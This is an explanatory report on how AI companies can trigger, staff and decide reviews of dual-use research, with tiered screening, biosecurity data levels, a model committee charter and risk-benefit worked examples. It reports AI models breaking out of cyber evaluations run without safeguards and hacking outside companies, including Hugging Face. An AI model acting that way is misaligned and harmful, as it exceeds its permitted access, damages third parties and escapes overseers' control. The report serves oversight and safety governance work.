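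OpenAI had not enabled its usual deployment safeguards because it wanted to test the model's cyber abilities. That is a legitimate reason, since testers can't measure how well a model attacks systems if it refuses every request to do so. But without these safeguards, an evaluation may be more hazardous than the product it is supposed to make safe, so reviewers should check how well the company has isolated the test.

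Anthropic had a similar problem when its Claude models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic said the models still had their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. One of the three models involved was an internal research test model.

Review triggers should also cover tests that outsiders run. OpenAI has described incidents in which its models reached the public internet during evaluations by other organizations. In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute had intentionally allowed internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability.

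Exempting tests is an easy mistake to make. When two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, they named the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require companies to report serious events only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." A company that copied this wording into its own review triggers could exclude the kind of incident the sponsors named.

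### Three tiers of review

A company can't hold a full committee review of every dataset and test. It can require a short form for every project, have experts screen some of the projects, and reserve full review for the few that need it.

The short form should take a few minutes. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes a good model, a free web tool developed at the Netherlands Biosecurity Office. It has 15 questions about the organism, the knowledge the research will produce, and the consequences of misuse. Researchers answer "yes," "no" or "unknown," and should discuss any "yes" or "unknown" with a biological risk adviser. Fifteen "no" answers make dual-use potential unlikely but don't rule it out. Researchers are supposed to repeat the scan when a project changes, when it produces an unexpected result and before they publish.

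Treating "unknown" like "yes" is especially useful under a deadline, because otherwise a busy engineer has a reason to leave a difficult question unexamined. The Dutch tool keeps the answers on the researcher's own computer, but an AI company would need to store them centrally to see whether people are filling in the forms honestly.

Because so many researchers don't think about misuse, most of the questions should ask about facts:

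- Will anyone switch off a safeguard?
- Will the model have internet access, or be able to run code?
- Does the training data include working attack code or measurements from pathogen experiments?
- Will anyone outside the team be able to use the result?

At the middle tier, one or two specialists read the plan and talk to the team. They can clear the project, with or without standard conditions, or send it to the full review body. A cybersecurity specialist may need only an hour to see that a project with a worrying title is a routine test.

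Bloomfield and colleagues propose similar steps for pathogen data. Investigators would classify their own data before collecting it, a trained committee would check the classification by a guaranteed date, and a national board would handle the most concerning experiments. Investigators could also appeal to an independent body. Without a way to appeal, a company team that disagrees with its classification may describe its next project more vaguely.

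### Biosecurity data levels

Bloomfield and colleagues also give the clearest example of tiers that rise with the hazard. Their five biosecurity data levels (BDLs) sort data by what an AI model might learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biology | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, meaning approved users under set conditions |
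| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and environmental stability, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Checks on each user's identity |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and drug resistance, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

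Each level adds security measures to those of the levels below it. BDL-1 data comes with access logs and download limits. At BDL-3 and above, researchers would run their code in a secure computing environment that holds the data, and could take out only results that have passed a check.

There is some evidence that withholding training data can limit what a model can do. Developers trained Evo 2, a DNA model, without the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms, and it performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. It improved when researchers later trained it on sequences from human viruses. Anyone who has the data can therefore undo some of the protection, which is a reason to restrict the data as well as the model.

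The order of the levels is less certain because it assumes that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences only, and they call the levels hypotheses for further testing. The definitions also depend on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model, the same phrase they criticize in older policy. They want a board of experts to replace that phrase with named virus families, data types and quantities.

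An AI company could use the same method outside biology. It might put public descriptions of software flaws in its lowest tier, working attack code in a higher one, and records of successful attacks on real networks in the highest.

### Screening 50,000 preprints

A company might also use software to check project descriptions for hazards that the researchers missed. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this on papers from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology.

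The researchers began with the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025. A search for the names of dangerous agents and related terms kept 2,361 of them, or 4.5%. The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as enhanced virulence and pandemic potential. They repeated this three times and flagged the 232 preprints that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

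If the 23% rate held for all 2,361 keyword matches, the flags would amount to about 1% of the bioRxiv preprints, not 23%. A flag also doesn't establish that a paper would help an attacker, because the model was not given methods sections and the study had no large-scale check by human experts.

The model also had instructions to count indirect evidence. One worked example in its prompt is a paper comparing how H5N1 strains from a human, a cow and a mountain lion spread among hamsters. Judging by its title, nobody enhanced a virus. The paper still gets a 3 for enhancement, which is enough to flag it, because comparing transmission "implies adaptation potential." That could be a good enough reason to ask for an expert's opinion, but not to stop a project.

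The scores also varied between repeated runs. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An alpha of 0.8 or more supports reliable conclusions, and 0.67 is the minimum for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on only eight of the 17 criteria and 0.8 on none. The paper gives several criteria different names in different places, so it is hard to tell which eight these were. The choice of model affected scores even more. Across all criteria, GPT-4.1 gave 1,000 preprints an average score of 1.16, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave the same preprints 0.19.

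To check the keyword search, Sharma and colleagues scored 500 random bioRxiv preprints that it had not matched. Their average score was only 0.02, so the search probably did not miss a large share of obvious cases. But it could have missed rare ones. If one unmatched preprint in 1,000 were hazardous, the search would have missed about 50, and a sample of 500 would have a 61% chance of containing none of them.

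Sharma and colleagues suggest that biosafety committees use such tools to decide what experts should read first. Companies could reasonably do the same, as long as a low score never cancels a "yes" on the form.

### An example with 400 projects a year

Suppose a company starts 400 projects a year, and 20 of them are hazardous enough to need full review. The form flags 80% of the hazardous projects and 10% of the others. Expert screeners then send 90% of the hazardous projects they see, and 20% of the others, to full review. A form takes half an hour, a screening four hours and a full review 40 hours.

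These rates are all assumptions. The table shows the results for them and for two variations. In one, hurried researchers fill in the form carelessly, so it flags only half of the hazardous projects. In the other, the company broadens the questions, so the form flags 95% of the hazardous projects but also 30% of the harmless ones.

| | Base case | Careless answers | Broader form |
|---|---|---|---|
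| Projects that experts screen | 54 | 48 | 133 |
| Harmless projects among them | 38 | 38 | 114 |
| Full reviews | 22 | 17 | 40 |
| Harmless projects among them | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| Hazardous projects missed | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| Staff hours | 1,300 | 1,100 | 2,300 |

Full review of all 400 projects would take 16,000 hours. The tiers save more than 90% of that work, but the company misses six hazardous projects, four of them at the form stage. The broader form would halve the number missed for about 1,000 more hours, roughly half a year of one person's time. The extra time looks worthwhile if a single missed project could lead to a break-in at another company.

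Careless answers reduce the workload, so a manager who saw only the caseload and the hours would think the system had become more efficient, even though it was missing nearly twice as many hazards.

One remedy is to check a random sample of the forms with no "yes" or "unknown" answers. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 allows such checks on up to a quarter of declarations of this kind. In the base case, the checks would add about 87 screenings and find one hazardous project on average. If people answered carelessly, the checks would find two or three, which would be an early sign that the form was failing.

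### How pressure changes what counts

A team under pressure can avoid triggering a review without lying. It can describe a new training run as a product improvement if the company reviews only research, or as a research prototype if the company reviews only products.

A project's stated purpose is just as easy to change. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recall that scientists who had reconstructed the 1918 flu virus added a statement to their 2005 paper, late in the revisions, that the fundamental purpose of the work was to protect public health. They may well have meant it, but a trigger based on stated purpose would have classified the same work differently before and after that edit. Triggers are harder to avoid when they depend on what the team will do, such as train on a certain kind of data or give a model certain permissions. Someone outside the team should also assign the tier, since the team's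 own manager may have a launch date to meet.

Teams can also move work to wherever the rules are looser. Sharma and colleagues note that biologists can avoid a strict journal's review by posting to a preprint server. Similarly, a team in a company could ask a contractor to run a test that the review body might question, so the trigger for review has to apply wherever the model is used, including outside the company.

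Splitting a project is harder to notice. Suppose one team collects examples of software flaws, another trains a model to find such flaws, and a third gives the model tools for running code. Each team could truthfully describe its work as routine, yet the finished system could find a flaw and break in through it. This can happen without any intent to avoid review, because companies divide work that way. The form should ask which other projects will use the result, and reviewers should assess the combined system whenever one project uses another's results.

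## Choosing the reviewers and deciding who can stop a project

Once a project reaches full review, someone has to judge it and someone, not necessarily the same person, has to be able to stop it. At OpenAI, for example, a group of senior staff advises the chief executive, who decides.

A company has four main options. It can appoint a committee of its own employees, add outside members to that committee, pay an external board, or let an executive decide after taking advice. The table gives a rough comparison.

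| | Expertise | Speed | Access to secrets | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee | Knows the company's models well, but may lack specialists in fields such as biology | Fast | Full | Low, because members' pay and careers depend on the company |
| Committee with outside members | Broader | Slower, because outsiders have other jobs | Full only if the company trusts the outsiders | Moderate, depending on who appoints them and how many there are |
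| Paid external board | Strong if it sees many similar projects | Fast if reviewing is its main business | Whatever the company chooses to share | Moderate, because the company is also its customer |
| Executive who decides on advice | As good as the advisers | Fastest | Full | Lowest, because the same person answers for revenue |

### Facebook's committee of employees

One of the best-documented internal committees came out of a scandal at Facebook. For a week in early 2012, the company's researchers made some posts containing emotional words less likely to appear in the news feeds of about one user in 2,500, to see whether this changed what those users wrote. The effect was small, but people tended to express the kind of emotion they had seen. The "emotional contagion" study caused an outcry when it was published in 2014, largely because nobody had asked those users for their consent.

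Jeffrey Hancock, a co-author of the Facebook study, worked at Cornell University, which has an IRB. According to *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, the board saw no need to review the study, because his part in it did not amount to direct work with human subjects. Facebook had run the experiment on its own, and he saw only the results, never the data. Financial Advisor noted that Facebook didn't need an IRB's approval either. An AI company could create the same gap by running a hazardous experiment itself and sending a university partner only the results.

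In October 2014, Facebook admitted that more people, including more senior ones, should have reviewed the study. Fortune (2014) reported that the company promised enhanced review of research on particular groups or "deeply personal" subjects, and set up a panel of employees from different parts of the company. A commentator in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2014) welcomed much of the announcement but found the promised review impossible to assess.

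Two Facebook employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the process in a law review article in 2016. Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, summarized the steps:

1. An employee proposes a study to a research lead, an expert in the field who has training in research ethics.
2. The lead can quickly approve routine work, such as testing the color of a button.
3. The lead sends any study of a particular population or a deeply personal topic to a group of five experts, and may send others too.
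4. The group weighs the benefits and risks, often with advice from other specialists. Research begins only when the full group agrees.

The last rule was strict because it let any one of the five reviewers block a study. But they could block only what a lead sent them, and the lead decided what counted as sensitive. The Benton Institute made this criticism in 2016 and added that Facebook had declined to name the five, all of whom were employees. The reviewers were also supposed to count benefits to Facebook when weighing a study.

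Facebook's internal review group included a communications expert, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*. Someone whose job is to protect the company's reputation has more reason to object to a study that would look bad than to a harmful one that outsiders will never hear about.

Facebook also created a public database of its published research, which eventually listed more than 470 papers. But Financial Advisor found that it omitted a December 2015 paper that two employees had written with Aleksandr Kogan, the academic at the center of the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Outsiders had no good way to find out whether the five reviewers made bad decisions, and none of this shows that they did.

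### Adding outside members

Biosafety committees already include outsiders. Under NIH's guidelines, each must have at least five members, two of them with no other connection to the institution. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, takes them as the closest model for reviewing AI research and borrows several features:

- clear categories of research that must be reviewed, so that similar projects get similar treatment in different places;
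- four risk groups and matching containment rules, like those for microbes, with harmless programs such as a game that adapts to its player in the lowest group;
- attention to national security and dual-use hazards;
- a designated official who is responsible for the institution's compliance;
- a way to send the riskiest projects to a federal committee.

Congress would have to authorize the federal committee. A company that adopts the rest of the design still needs somewhere to send its hardest cases, and its board of directors is the obvious place.

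Jordan wants the committee to answer only narrow questions about what harm a project might do, and to leave arguments about the overall value of AI to others. At Facebook, by contrast, the same five people weighed risks against benefits. A committee that judges only harm is harder to sway with a revenue forecast, but someone else then has to decide whether a project is worth its risks.

Jordan borrows from animal research the idea that specialists need real power. Veterinarians gradually gained influence on animal care committees, and Jordan wants experts in AI systems to have a similar role. In a company, this would mean giving a security engineer a vote instead of only inviting the engineer to present.

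The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) describes how ethics committees were handling AI research. The institute, a British research organization, reviewed earlier studies and held workshops and interviews with committee members and researchers. It found that many committees lacked the time, training and expertise to judge AI projects, and that their members were often unpaid volunteers. Many committees also reviewed projects only before they began, although some risks became clear later.

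Corporate labs often had more resources than universities, but many kept their review procedures and decisions secret. They also made outside experts sign strict non-disclosure agreements. In extreme cases, this secrecy made research partners suspicious of the company's review. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended more openness, wider membership, payment for members' time, and several stages of review for high-risk work.

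These findings come from interviews and workshops, so they can't show how common each problem is. The institute also focused mainly on harms to society, such as racial bias. An AI company reviewing dual-use research can't simply drop its confidentiality agreements, because details of a hazard may help someone exploit it. But it can write them so that outside members can still take a concern to the board or a regulator.

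Another advantage of outsiders is that they can resign without losing their main income. In 2022, nine members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned over the company's plan for armed drones.

### Paying an external board

Medicine has a large industry of commercial IRBs, which review studies for a fee. A drug company that wants to run a trial at 50 hospitals can hire one board to review it, instead of waiting for 50 committees. But the board depends on fees from the companies whose trials it reviews, and they can take their next trial elsewhere if it is too strict.

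Rosenfeld, a former president of one such firm, Western IRB, recalled that people had seriously doubted whether firms could do ethical review for profit, because sponsors and scientists were paying for it instead of participants. Coons quotes Rosenfeld as saying that board members mean well and care about protecting people, but follow procedures set by the companies that convene them. An AI company considering an outside board should therefore check who writes the board's procedures as well as who sits on it.

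The Institute for Progress argues that an independent board that reviews hundreds of a particular kind of complex trial learns the common mistakes, while a university IRB may see only one a year. With that experience, the independent board can work faster and more consistently, and may protect participants better. The institute wants academic researchers to be free to choose among accredited boards, which it argues would give IRBs a reason to improve.

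Critics worry that sponsors would choose the most lenient board, and a little evidence supports this. In 1998, US government inspectors reported a few cases in which sponsors or researchers who disliked one board's response had switched to another without telling the new board about the first. The FDA considered requiring sponsors and researchers to disclose earlier reviews but dropped the idea in 2006 because it had not found enough evidence of a problem. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, since without disclosure the new board may never learn that another one objected.

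A board may also become more lenient simply because it knows sponsors could shop around, even if they don't. In 2009 government investigators got a commercial board to approve a fictitious study, but one failure can't show how often commercial boards are too lenient, or whether university boards do better. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* calls on Congress to have the health department develop measures of how well IRBs assess trials, including how well they protect patients.

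Review boards would probably have a stronger incentive to please their clients in AI than in medicine. A medical board with 200 equal clients loses 0.5% of its revenue if one leaves, but a board with five equal AI clients loses 20%. A company that wants honest advice could hire a board for a fixed term, pay in advance and promise not to seek a second opinion without disclosing the first. The company's directors should choose the review board, so that reviewers don't owe their contract to the team they are reviewing.

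An external board also sees only what the company shows it. In November 2026, OpenAI began a trial in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its safety work from inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the trial appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

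### Letting an executive decide

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), three groups share the work:

- The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, advises. It reads reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and can recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards.
- OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides. It can accept any remaining risk.
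- The Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors oversees these decisions. The board can reverse them.

This makes one person clearly responsible and allows quick decisions in an emergency. But the same person has to answer for the company's revenue and its position against rivals. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster," so it can't block a release by withholding its advice.

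Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who wants to stay has a reason not to object too often. It chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. But the framework's appendix on decision-making has no rules on quorum, recusal or written dissent.

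The board committee is therefore the main check. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. OpenAI's restructuring that October strengthened this power. To get approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that the committee, now part of its parent nonprofit's board, could require safeguards or halt a release. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

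The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence of the committee's power than a written rule that nobody has tested, although the testimony does not establish which models were delayed or why.

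The campaign group also found reasons to doubt the committee's independence. In September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The committee's members were part-time, and there was no public evidence that they had their own staff to help them oversee the company. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told them about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

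OpenAI has since added to these arrangements without clearly changing who decides. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU laws, refers readers to the 2025 appendix for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. For EU purposes, the framework gives oversight to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023.

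OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The advisory group may check decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The advisory group also settles disagreements about whether to publish an incident.

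Changes in personnel can matter as much as changes in the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and the company planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety (Chen, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026). This could give safety staff more influence over research, but it would also make the same person responsible for both progress and caution. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that month, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

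Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have also kept these decisions inside the company:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which it has since revised, left the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, after they had sought advice from inside and outside the company. They would generally inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust elects some of the directors, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic.
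- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, also revised since, assigned approval of its response to a dangerous capability to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council.
- Microsoft's framework of the same month left decisions to executive officers or people they delegated.

Anthropic's arrangement requires the chief executive and one other person to agree, which offers some protection against a rushed decision by the chief executive. That protection is weaker because the chief executive is normally the other person's boss.

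### A specimen charter

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier list five questions a company has to answer: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it needs.

The charter below shows one way to set up the review of dual-use research. It describes a committee with mostly outside members, a small full-time staff and the power to make binding decisions. The committee reports to the board's safety committee, whose members should not be company executives. The numbers are starting points that a company could adjust.

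| Subject | Clause | Pressure it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The board's safety committee appoints five voting members and three alternates for a single four-year term. Three of the voting members and two of the alternates come from outside the company. | Executives choosing agreeable reviewers, and reviewers pleasing executives to keep their seats |
| Pay | Outside members receive a fixed fee and hold no shares in the company or its rivals. No member's bonus depends on a launch. | A personal financial interest in approval |
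| Removal | Only the safety committee may remove a member, for misconduct or inability to serve, after giving written reasons and hearing a reply. The company needs its consent to dismiss an employee who is a member. | Punishment for an unwelcome decision |
| Quorum | Four people must take part, including two outsiders and an expert in the hazard. Without them, the project waits. | A hurried meeting while the likely critics are away |
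| Recusal | Members withdraw if they worked on the project, manage its staff or would gain personally from it. An alternate takes their place. | People judging their own work |
| Power to halt | A project may not pass a gate if two members object. Between gates, any member or the safety engineer on duty may stop work for up to 72 hours. | A launch date, or reluctance to interrupt an expensive training run |
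| Appeal | The project team or the chief executive may appeal to the safety committee, which replies in writing within ten working days. The halt stays in force until then. | An executive overruling reviewers to meet a deadline |
| Written dissent | Any member may attach a dissent, which the staff send unedited to the safety committee and keep with the decision. | Pressure to appear unanimous, and objections that disappear from the record |

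The two-objection rule is a compromise. Suppose that a project has a serious flaw, that each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing it, and that each has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound project by mistake. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Objections needed to stop a project | Chance of stopping a flawed project | Chance of stopping a sound project |
|---|---|---|
| One, as at Facebook | 83% | 23% |
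| Two | 47% | 2% |
| Three, a simple majority | 16% | 0.1% |

Majority rule will usually let through a flaw that only specialists can see. Facebook's rule catches most flaws but also stops nearly a quarter of sound projects, and managers would soon look for ways around it. Requiring two objections to stop a project still lets through about half of the flawed ones. Reviewers should therefore share their concerns before voting, because one specialist's explanation may persuade the others.

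These figures would be worse if all five reviewers worked for the same company and had the same launch date in mind, since they might all stay silent for the same reason. This is the main argument for including outside reviewers, even when they know less about the technology.

The engineer on duty needs the power to halt a test because dangerous situations can develop between meetings. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the cyber evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face break-in, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required," according to Not For Private Gain. A board committee couldn't have corrected that judgment unless someone had told it. The charter would let one worried engineer stop the test first and explain afterwards. Some of those stops will be mistakes, so they expire after 72 hours.

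The removal clause protects only committee members, but they depend on what other employees tell them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, they argued that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said that, as far as they knew, their contacts with outside organizations had been part of their jobs. This is only their side of the dispute, but a company could avoid some of this fear by having the safety committee review any dismissal of someone who had recently raised a concern with the reviewers, and by writing down what employees may discuss with outsiders.

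Pay is harder to fix because many employees of AI companies own shares. Even a member with no launch bonus gains if a release raises the company's value. Asking employees to sell their shares would make it hard to recruit anyone senior. The charter allows this conflict for two of the five members and relies on the other three to offset it.

If a company holds 22 full reviews a year and each takes six hours of reading and discussion, each outside member would have to work 132 hours a year, or more than three working weeks. Unpaid volunteers are unlikely to keep that up. A startup with 30 employees probably can't afford such a committee. It could share an external board with other small companies, but it should still name someone inside who can stop a test at night.

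## Weighing risks and benefits when a rival may do the work anyway

A review body that can stop a project still needs a way to decide whether it should. In a company, someone will soon argue that a rival is building the same thing and will release it anyway, so holding back would cost the company money and protect nobody. The argument sometimes has merit, but reviewers can't judge it until they know what harm the project could do and how much of that harm the company would add.

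### The assessment in six steps

Suppose an AI company has built a tool that finds security flaws in the websites of online shops and writes code to prove that each flaw is real. Shops could use it to fix their sites, and criminals could use it to steal card numbers. An assessment might go like this:

1. Name the harm and who could cause it. "Cyber misuse" is too vague. "A small gang with basic programming skills steals card numbers from shops with outdated software" gives testers something to try.
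2. Estimate what the tool adds. If the gang could do the same with free software, the tool adds little. If each theft now takes an expert a week, it may add a lot.
3. Estimate the benefit and who receives it. Fewer thefts would benefit shops and their customers. Revenue would benefit the company, so it belongs on a separate line.
4. List the safeguards and the evidence that each one works. The company might sell the tool only to firms whose identity it has checked, and watch for customers who scan sites they don't own.
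5. State what remains uncertain. Reviewers should give a range for each estimate and name the test result that would change their minds.
6. Record the decision, with its reasons, its conditions and a date for looking at it again.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* splits similar paperwork into two reports. The first covers what a model can do, and the second lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A gang stealing card numbers would do far less harm than that, so a company needs a lower threshold for a tool like this one.

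The second step depends on the baseline, meaning what attackers could do without the new model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares 12 companies' frameworks and includes several baselines. OpenAI compared the help a novice could get from a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI as its baseline. One of Anthropic's tests for safeguards, since revised, used "other available tools," which can include the previous generation of AI models.

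Reviewers who compare each new model only with the latest available tools can miss a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten successive models each make an attack 10% more likely than the one before, each adds little, but together they make it 2.6 times as likely. Reviewers should therefore report the increase over both the latest tools and those available in a fixed year.

### Capability tests and expert judgment

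A capability test measures whether a model can do a dangerous task, such as breaking into a practice network. Testers should use a version that rarely refuses, because attackers may find a way around refusals. OpenAI does this and treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to make a model perform better. It starts with automated tests that have preset warning scores. If it needs more evidence, it can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts.

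According to METR, xAI's framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The test measures refusals rather than capability, so a model could pass even if it were able to answer every question. Such a model would become dangerous if someone stole it and removed the refusals.

Tests can't show how many criminals would try the tool or how quickly shops would fix their sites, so reviewers need estimates from people who know the field. Each expert should write down an estimate before hearing anyone else's, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others. The company should keep the estimates and compare them with what happens, because experts can be badly wrong about how much AI helps an attacker.

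### A trial with 153 novices

A randomized trial can measure that help directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work that resembles the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people).

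The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

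AI users did somewhat better on smaller measures. In the cell task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

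The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had overestimated both the beginners and the models, predicting completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

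This is fairly good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist in two months, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. It also provides little information about the most capable beginners, which matters because a terrorist group would not choose its members at random. Five people completed the core tasks without AI, although the researchers had simplified some of the work and supplied the materials.

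The result does not justify calling a model from late 2026 safe, because participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and the study included nothing released since August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They also note that newer biology systems make fewer errors in analyzing sequences, where participants had trouble.

The trial still gives reviewers a reason not to treat a high score on a biology quiz as proof that a model helps in a real laboratory. But to argue that beginners would still fail with its newest model, a company needs a new trial with that model.

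### Safety cases

A company can ask the project team to turn its evidence into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries used them first. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI and urged governments to encourage companies to produce and share them.

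Safety cases put the burden of proof on the team. In an ordinary review, reviewers look for a reason to stop the project, and they may not find one if time runs out before testing is finished. With a safety case, the team has to argue that the project is safe, so a missing test weakens its argument and counts against the launch.

For the shop tool, the team might claim that selling it to approved firms won't noticeably increase card theft. It could support this by claiming that identity checks keep out 90% of criminals and that monitoring catches 80% of those who get in. Only 2% would then succeed, if the two safeguards fail independently. But a criminal who steals an honest firm's account passes the identity check, and monitoring may miss them too because their activity looks normal. Reviewers should question the assumption of independence before debating the percentages.

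Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, requires an internal body to find a safety case adequate before the company releases a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds. The same rule also covers large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research.

OpenAI applied the idea to training on September 28, 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI describes that as an "aspirational north star." It acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Evidence about the last model may not apply to the next one.

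The guidelines are more specific about procedure, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

- The safety case covers how the company trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
- Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders from research and safety, along with the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
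- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A new problem that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.
- Auditors get enough access to check the claims.

Other companies could easily copy the dissent report. Disagreeing takes less courage when it is someone's assigned job. The veto is also stricter than the rule in the *Preparedness Framework*, which lets the chief executive overrule the advisers. However, everyone who holds a veto is still a senior employee.

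OpenAI published the guidelines while it was still putting them into practice. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers it dismissed in October, had co-led its safety-case program, according to Korbak and colleagues.

### "If we don't, a rival will"

Suppose that misuse of the shop tool would cost an expected $20 million a year, or $40 million over two years, and that there is a 60% chance a rival will release an equivalent tool after six months.

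If the company holds back, there is no harm for the first six months. The rival's tool has a 60% chance of appearing and would cause $30 million of harm over the remaining 18 months, so the expected harm is $18 million. The marginal harm of the company's release is therefore $40 million − $18 million = $22 million, compared with $40 million if no rival existed.

The answer depends on what the reviewers assume about the rival. The table shows the expected harm over two years, in millions of dollars.

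| Assumption | If the company releases | If it holds back | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 60% chance of a rival after six months | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Rival certain after six months | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 60% chance of a rival after a year | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 60% chance after six months, and shops use the delay to halve the later harm | 40 | 9 | 31 |
| 60% chance after six months, and two tools cause 25% more harm than one | 44.5 | 18 | 26.5 |

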